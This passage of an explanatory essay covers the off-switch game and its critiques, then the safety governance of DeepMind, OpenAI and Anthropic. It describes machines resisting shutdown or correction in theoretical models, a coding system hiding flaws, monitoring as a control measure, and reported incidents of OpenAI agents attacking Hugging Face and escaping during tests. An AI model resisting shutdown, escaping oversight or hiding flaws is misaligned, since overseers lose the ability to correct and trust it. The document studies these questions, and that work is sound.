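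Real people make mistakes. Say the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. She then allows a good act with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only if *e*, the chance of human error, is below one third. The machine must also be uncertain about *U*. If it is certain that *U* is +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − *e*), so any chance of human error removes the reason to defer.

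Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see nothing wrong with a machine not deferring to a person in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer him an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. For other cases they derive a general condition, assuming that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of deferring is then *σ*² times a measure of how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of *U*, minus the size of *μ* times the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is therefore more worthwhile when the machine is more uncertain, and less so when the person is more erratic.

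A very uncertain machine would be of little use. In the Berkeley simulations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but choose worse, and this loss grew with the number of options. The paper does not discuss it, but this trade-off gives a company a commercial reason to err on the side of confidence, since customers will notice an assistant that keeps asking for permission sooner than they notice one that is slightly too sure of itself.

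### What the game takes for granted

The proof is correct, and most of the objections concern its assumptions. The biggest assumption is that the machine already tries to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a machine to do this is a difficult open problem. A machine with a different goal learns from an attempt to switch it off only that the person disapproves, and it may have no reason to act on that.

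Soares and colleagues raised a related worry a year before the off-switch paper. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine is uncertain what satisfies people, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the correct answer is among the possibilities the machine considers.

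*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) turns this worry into a small game. A machine can take a safe option worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, each with probability one half. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the person says, even if she orders a shutdown. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which makes the machine worse than having no machine. A machine hard-coded to obey the shutdown command did better, worth 0.9 on average, as long as it could not find a way around the button. Microsoft's draft rule against resisting shutdown is closer to this hard-coded obedience than to the off-switch game.

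The objection is serious because people need an off switch mainly when the designers have given the machine a wrong picture of human preferences, and in those cases the theorem may not apply.

The person's mistakes can also matter much more than in my numerical example's generous case of one third.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90 with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable. The difference is so small that Rob does better not to ask once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. An error rate above that is plausible, because people mishear, change the subject and deceive themselves about what they want.

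Rob may be right to book, because if its prior beliefs about Alice are sensible, a refusal is probably a mistake. But Neth replies that choosing the right prior is presumably as hard as writing down the right objective, which the game was meant to spare designers from doing. Progress in AI could make matters worse in two ways, because a more capable system may be more certain of its conclusions and people may find its proposals harder to judge.

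The game also assumes that the machine has no relevant information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has. The payoffs are:

| The user's system | Old code | New code |
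|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The user and assistant do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the best policy sometimes has the machine act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information made the machine defer less, so a company cannot assume that showing people more information will make its AI defer to them more.

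The result also assumes that asking has no downside. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4, so the machine should stop asking if a question reduces the payoff by more than 2.8. An agent that takes thousands of steps would incur that loss repeatedly, and the delay may also do harm, as Wiener's worry about speed suggests.

Trained systems may not satisfy the model's assumptions about reasoning either. The machine in the game assigns a probability to each possible value of *U*, updates those probabilities exactly as the evidence requires and picks the option with the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a machine that expects to update badly can have a reason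 to refuse free information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the original assumptions about the machine's beliefs and human errors as typically unrealistic, so it works out the machine's choice for any pattern of either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) moves the model closer to machine learning and finds that, when people are imperfectly rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its switch. Developers could use that result as a warning about overconfident models, but it does not show how to train a safe one.

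The off-switch game refutes the strong claim that any rational machine must resist shutdown. It shows that a machine could have a reason to accept correction, under conditions nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Other researchers are still looking for conditions that are easier to meet. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that it claims works for any goal and meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for successors. Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, still defines the problem by the 2015 list.

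CHAI has been fairly open about the weaknesses of its own idea. Russell is a co-author of the paper on private information, and Neth thanks an audience at a CHAI workshop for discussing his criticism. A company could be equally open, but would find it harder if it had already advertised the switch as a safety feature.

### Oxford closes its institute

A university can give researchers years to find the flaws in an idea only if it keeps employing them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, lasted from 2005 to 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it to study large questions about humanity's future, above all threats to human survival such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics, and he wrote *Superintelligence* there. The institute's AI governance group left in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

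Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's farewell statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its existence, blamed a clash between a fast-moving institute and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. Oxford said little more than that it regularly reviews how it organises research. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s, which may have cost the institute support, but the freeze began at least two years earlier. Most of the detail comes from the institute's side, so the faculty's reasons remain partly unknown.

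Someone at Oxford clearly had the power to say no to the institute, but not to any AI system. No university researcher discussed here could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. A researcher can refuse to publish a method or accept a grant, though her employer can decide not to keep her.

The closure also shows that outside money does not secure an institute's place in a university. The institute had attracted large donations, but the freeze stopped it from raising more. Academic freedom protects what researchers say better than it protects their jobs, and the Oxford staff depended on contracts that the faculty could let lapse. CHAI looks less exposed because its director and faculty members hold regular professorships. One closure does not show that universities are bad hosts in general, and Oxford housed the institute for 19 years, longer than most AI companies have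 existed.

### What companies and universities study

Universities might still check a company's decisions from outside. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how well placed they are to do so. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

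One study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from a public database, and added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. A keyword search and then an OpenAI language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. To avoid counting joint papers twice, the study credited each institution with a share of the paper based on how many of the authors worked there.

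On that basis, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers had more citations, 119,845 compared with 78,858. The average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most cited universities combined. About 16% of company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers, so the study does not support the complaint that companies ignore safety.

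Companies and universities study different kinds of safety. Company research concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while universities gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from companies. Strauss and colleagues also found a notable absence of company research on the safety of agents, little more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

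They attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that treats the model as the source of danger. They name CHAI as one of the centres through which this philosophy reached universities. The criticism has some merit, since the off-switch game doesn't address a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm. But if a system might one day resist correction, someone has to study the model before release, when a failure can still be reversed.

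The study has limits that affect this dispute. Its alignment category includes work on making models helpful as well as work on deception and power-seeking, so the totals don't measure how much company research concerned human control. The model classified papers by their titles and abstracts and could assign each to only one category. The dataset also lacks usable data for OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, and the researchers did not search Meta's website. The study covers only American universities, so it leaves out those in China. A count of publications also omits research that companies don't publish, which is a serious gap now that some publish less for competitive reasons.

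### Computers, access and people

Training a frontier model is beyond any university's ordinary budget. Stanford's *AI Index* estimated that Google used about $191 million of compute to train Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023. CHAI's five-year renewal would have paid for about a sixteenth of that. According to the same index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. These figures are old, and companies have since trained larger models.

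Some questions take less compute to study than others. The off-switch game needed mathematics, and the experiment on insecure code described earlier needed only a small training set. University teams can also study models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But they can't learn from these models whether a company's newest system behaves differently from the ones it has released.

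Outside researchers need access to AI companies' data and models to act as a check on them, and Strauss and colleagues describe how little they have. Companies hold the records of users' conversations, the reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can usually send questions to a model but cannot inspect its workings. Academic partnerships typically impose tight restrictions and require the company's approval before publication, which makes the researcher a poor check on the company. Even the METR staff who examined Anthropic's internal data could not publish their results.

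Strauss and colleagues propose that academics get limited samples of companies' operating records, accredited auditors get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators get the power to demand the rest. Companies would get protection from some liability in return. Outsiders need this access to check what companies do, but only the regulators would have any power to act on what they saw.

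University researchers are free to spend ten years on a question and publish the answer even if it never leads to a product. Industry reduces that freedom partly by hiring researchers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The off-switch paper lists Pieter Abbeel as working at both Berkeley and OpenAI, and Anca Dragan later went to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind. Researchers who move can bring ideas about corrigibility to the companies that need them, but this leaves fewer people to examine those companies from outside. The prospect of industry jobs also gives students a reason to avoid offending a future employer.

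Industry money raises a similar problem. The off-switch paper's acknowledgements include Berkeley DeepDrive, a research centre on automated driving that companies help to fund. Nothing suggests that the sponsors influenced the result, and others can easily check a theorem. A judgement about whether a sponsor's new model is safe to release would be much harder to check, so readers would want to know who funded the work. Some researchers have looked for employers that are neither companies nor universities, such as LawZero, the non-profit that the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

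## DeepMind and OpenAI: promises to protect long-term safety from commercial pressure

Two of the companies that have hired Berkeley's researchers, DeepMind and OpenAI, had founders who shared much of Russell's concern. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, which Legg already thought might endanger humanity. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone. Building strong AI took far more money than a university could raise, so both companies took money from business. Both also tried to prevent their commercial backers from deciding what happened once the AI became dangerous.

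### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders required Google to agree to an ethics board and to a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), in The Economist's magazine 1843, gave the fullest account of the ethics board requirement. The two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

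This was a remarkable concession for a buyer, since Google gave up in advance the most valuable product it might get from the purchase. But the right covered only general AI, and someone would first have to declare that a system qualified. Neither company ever named the board's members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a "safety council", probably an early form of the same board, that met once, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk concluded that the council was worthless.

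DeepMind's founders apparently wanted more protection too, since they spent years negotiating with Google for it. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had asked for an independent legal structure, like those used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google had just ended the talks. Instead, a review body of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

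Google had an ordinary commercial reason to refuse DeepMind independence. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Few owners would cover losses on that scale and also give up control. The founders had their best chance to secure independence before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress in AI. Hassabis took charge of the combined company, Google DeepMind. This gave him influence over far more of Google's research and made him responsible for Gemini, the family of models Google uses to compete with OpenAI.

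The military condition did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. He and his co-author cited international competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, according to TIME. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2014 agreement on general AI is still in force.

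### DeepMind's 2025 safety paper

DeepMind has been much more open about its technical plans. Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues set them out over 145 pages in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They consider systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they sort severe risks by who or what causes the harm:

| Risk | How the harm comes about | Example |
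|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker gets help with attacking a power grid |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | A coding system hides a flaw in its own work |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | A system running a grid overloads a line that needs repair |
| Structural risks | Many people and systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Competing companies each cut their testing time |

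Whether an AI has made a mistake or is misaligned depends on what it knows as well as what it does. Matthias's robot dog made a mistake because it did not know that its galloping would hurt a child. If it had known and galloped anyway, it would have been misaligned.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think ordinary engineering, such as careful testing and gradual release, can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions that no developer can supply alone. That focus is sensible for a technical paper, but commercial pressure is itself a structural risk. DeepMind's main safety plan therefore leaves out the problem that the company's founders wanted the ethics board and the independent structure to solve.

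The plan also rests on five assumptions:

1. Developers will keep using roughly the present methods, in which models learn from data with ever more compute.
2. AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
4. AI may take over AI research and greatly speed it up.
5. Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more compute and effort, without large sudden jumps.

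Most of the plan depends on smooth growth, because researchers can then test safeguards on today's models and strengthen them as the models improve. But as Shah and colleagues recognise, growth that is smooth relative to effort can still be very fast in calendar time. If AI made research ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks. A team that needed two months to check each generation of models would fall behind even without a sudden jump.

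The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. First, developers try to train a model that does what they intend, using other AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Second, in case the training fails, they monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy. This second defence is meant to work without the off-switch game's assumption that the machine's goal is to serve its user.

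When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide what to do. DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, and an AGI Safety Council that Legg leads. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company said that when a model reaches a danger threshold, bodies such as these two councils or a compliance council at Google would review the response. It did not say which council decides, or what happens if Google's executives disagree. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), including Russell, found it unclear which body inside DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Presumably Hassabis or Pichai could stop a release, but both are also responsible for Google's market position, and DeepMind has not publicly identified anyone who could overrule them.

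### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it had almost no revenue. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that its primary duty was to humanity. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

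No other company discussed here has promised as much, and the Charter even gives a time frame of two years. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough, and a company that did not want to stop could find fault with any rival on one of these counts. Two years no longer seems far off. Alex Turner forecasts superintelligence in a year to 18 months, which would meet the two-year condition if one careful laboratory were clearly ahead.

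OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so openly, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This openness to relaxing its requirements in response to a competitor differs from its position in 2018, when it named a careful rival's lead as a reason to stop competing.

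The Charter formally remains in force. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California to keep publishing the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed the restructuring, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it still stood by the promise to stop and assist, and to say what it had done to prepare. To keep this promise, a company would need at least to decide who would assess its rivals, how often, and what would happen to its contracts with customers and investors if it stopped.

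### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its most concrete promise on 5 July 2023. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a "Superalignment" team that would try to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI would give this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, and then use large amounts of compute to run many copies of it to help solve the problem. This required a training method that still worked when people could no longer judge the answers, and ways to check the resulting system. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its checks caught them.

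Its best-known result concerned the training method. Nobody could yet test how well people supervise a superhuman system, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues replaced both sides with existing models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model stood in for the people and a strong one for the superintelligence. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how far it rose above its teacher. If the weak model scores *w*, the strong model scores *s* after training on correct answers, and it scores *x* after training on the weak model's answers, the share of the gap recovered is

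(*x* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

With scores of 60, 90 and 75, for example, the strong model has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found about the same recovery on language tasks when they used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4. When they also rewarded the strong model for keeping its own confident answers where they differed from the weaker model's, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

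So a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out abilities it lacks. The results were much worse on predicting which answer people will prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that human errors may be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4, and that GPT-4's training text had already included people doing tasks like these. Training text won't include people doing tasks that no human can do. The experiment gave researchers something to measure, which the field had lacked, but a method that recovers 80% of the gap would not be enough if the missing 20% included telling the truth.

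Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Leike explained in a series of posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and thought it should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

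Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in a longer statement that the company had raised awareness of the risks and laid foundations for safe release, and that it would need rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities" in the future. They did not address the complaint about compute. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research.

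About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn, for a May 2024 Fortune article, that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20% of compute. They said its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the requests never came near the promised amount. These sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name, and no published figures contradict it.

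The wording of the promise was part of the trouble. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the team should get 20% each year or 20% spread over four years. The promise also covered only 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. If that total was 100 units, the team would get 20, which would be 2.5% of the total once OpenAI had 800. The company could have kept its promise while the share of compute it used for controlling superintelligence fell every year. The promise had no schedule and no outside auditor, and the executives who decided whether to honour it also wanted the chips for products.

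After leaving, Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own company. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, nearly half of the roughly 30 people there who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by that August. He told Fortune (2024) that such people were "being increasingly marginalized". Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought concern about these risks was overhyped, according to the same article, and some of OpenAI's managers may have agreed with them. If so, OpenAI should not have promised a fifth of its compute to the problem.

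### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI closed another group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news of the next closure in February 2026. OpenAI had created the seven-person Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Despite its name, the team did not chiefly do technical alignment research. OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". In a post quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, he said he would study how the world changes in response to AI. By August he had left the company. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, described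 the closure as part of a wider move to spread safety and mission work across research and product teams. Losing this team mattered less for control than losing Superalignment, but it left OpenAI with fewer people whose job was to remind their colleagues of the mission.

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to find out whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

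Engadget, which had repeated the story, apologised for the error in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was the departure of the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro. Constantin (2026), who had also repeated the story, added the denial to her original article in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each look after one kind of risk.

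The argument is therefore partly about wording, but it matters more whether anyone still assesses a model as a whole. An AI that is good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than it appears when each skill is assessed separately. Constantin wrote that no single team did this any longer. According to OpenAI, Jain does, or at least the people responsible for each part of the work report to her. The team has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its first head moved to other work in July 2024, his successor stepped down within a year, and Scandinaro had left by August 2026.

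### What the nonprofit can stop

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit has controlled since, and capped what investors could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had a clear legal right to do so, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

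In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, set conditions for allowing the restructuring.

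The most important conditions concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Altman belonged to the committee himself until September 2024, when he stepped down and it gained the authority to delay launches instead of merely making recommendations, as Fortune (2024) reported. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) put its powers into a signed agreement:

- The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
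- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the information it receives.
- The Foundation must warn the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. After Altman left in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's best-informed critics, has since joined them, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has no vote on the company's board. He also advises the US government on AI, but in that role he will recuse himself from anything that concerns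 OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

On paper, this answers the question of who can say no better than DeepMind has. But the agreement mentions halting a release and not halting training. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security, which might well cover training and testing. But OpenAI has not published the contract or said how it reads those words, as Not For Private Gain point out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company's decisions at each stage, from training onwards, "may be reviewed" by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. "May" leaves open whether anyone has to ask the committee first. OpenAI's leaders can also override the advisory group, which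 the Future of Life Institute reviewers want to change.

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its powers, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quote this testimony even though it is awkward for their case, which makes it more credible. Kolter did not say which releases the committee had delayed or for how long. The real test of its independence would be stopping a model that the company was determined to release, and nobody has reported such a case.

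Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony suggests that this goes too far. The critics have a stronger case about the committee's independence. When OpenAI restructured, the two boards were identical apart from Kolter, so directors who had approved a sales plan at one meeting would have to disregard it at the next. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a condition that, within a year, two directors, including the committee's chair, must sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet it. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. If it has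 none, it must rely largely on the company for information about the company. The group does not know whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes.

The Attorneys General provide some outside oversight. California's Attorney General can ask questions at regular meetings and go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. This protects the committee's powers but does not let the Attorney General decide that a particular model is unsafe.

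### How much a delay puts at risk

OpenAI's sales have grown greatly since it promised the Superalignment team its compute. The figures below are annualised, which means they project recent sales over a full year. They come from press reports, mostly citing unnamed people. The Information reported the first two, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) gives the others.

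| Date | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Safety work around that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1.6 billion | Superalignment publishes its first main result |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | OpenAI has dissolved Superalignment the month before |
| End of 2025 | $24 billion | The Foundation's committee has its powers in writing |
| August 2026 | About $40 billion | OpenAI denies breaking up Preparedness |

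OpenAI's revenue grew about 25-fold in under three years. Much of the growth in 2026 came after it released GPT-5.6, according to ETV Bharat, so its income depends heavily on releases, which the committee can delay. Anthropic's reported revenue had reached $47 billion by May, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A one-month delay would have been a nuisance in 2018, but now it could lose customers to a rival and worry investors. The revenue growth does not prove that sales caused the changes to the safety teams, and a richer company can also afford more safety research.

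### Should safety staff have a team of their own?

OpenAI's defence of its reorganisations has changed little since 2024. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that more powerful technology requires "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

He has a reasonable case. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and hard to change, and engineers may start to see safety as that team's job instead of their own. The engineers who noticed the agents' strange traffic in May 2026 did not understand what it meant, and a safety specialist working beside them might have. Integration has also not stopped OpenAI from holding models back. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported Jain's explanation in September that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite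 meet the bar" for release.

The defence works much better for Preparedness's work than for Superalignment's. Preparedness tested models that OpenAI was about to use or sell, so its staff could do that job inside the teams that built them. Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet. Product teams don't need to know how to supervise a superhuman AI researcher for their next launch, so a Superalignment researcher who joins one will probably end up working on the launch instead.

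Integration also changes who judges the safety staff. A specialist whose manager has to meet a launch date may hesitate to report a problem that would delay it. Banks have long dealt with this conflict. In 2012 a JPMorgan unit lost about $6 billion on trades, and the bank's own inquiry found that some of the unit's risk managers did not feel independent enough of the people they were meant to monitor. Large banks therefore usually keep risk staff close to the traders but also have a separate risk department, whose head can go directly to the board.

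OpenAI could do the same without undoing its reorganisation. Specialists could work inside the research and product teams, while a small group employed by the Foundation could run its own tests and report to Kolter's committee. As OpenAI moves more safety staff into teams with products to deliver, the committee has a greater need for people who do not depend on those teams for information or promotions.

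## Anthropic: the promise to pause and how it was weakened

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. They set out to build the most capable AI systems themselves, and their Claude models now compete directly with those of OpenAI and Google. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic had never had to stop training because of it.

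### Why a cautious company joined the race

Anthropic's founders reasoned that powerful AI was probably coming whatever they did, and that the world would be safer if careful people built some of the leading systems. A company that builds leading models can study the newest ones, which university researchers mostly cannot. Governments consult it, and competitors may copy its safeguards. Anthropic hopes for this copying and calls it a "race to the top" in the post that announced its 2026 policy (Anthropic, 2026).

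Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring companies to publish such frameworks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for this even though he criticises the new policy. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies in 2023, so Anthropic probably cannot claim all the credit.

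Critics object that Anthropic speeds up the race it fears, because each strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next one sooner, and Anthropic's success attracts more money to the industry. Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. By March 2024 Anthropic was advertising a new Claude model as better than its rivals on most of the common tests.

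Nobody can know whether the other companies would have moved more slowly in those years without Anthropic. But the founders' argument depends on Anthropic acting differently from its rivals when caution would put it at a disadvantage. If it would make the same choices, it adds another competitor and very little safety. The promise to pause was the best public evidence that it would choose differently.

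### How the policy worked

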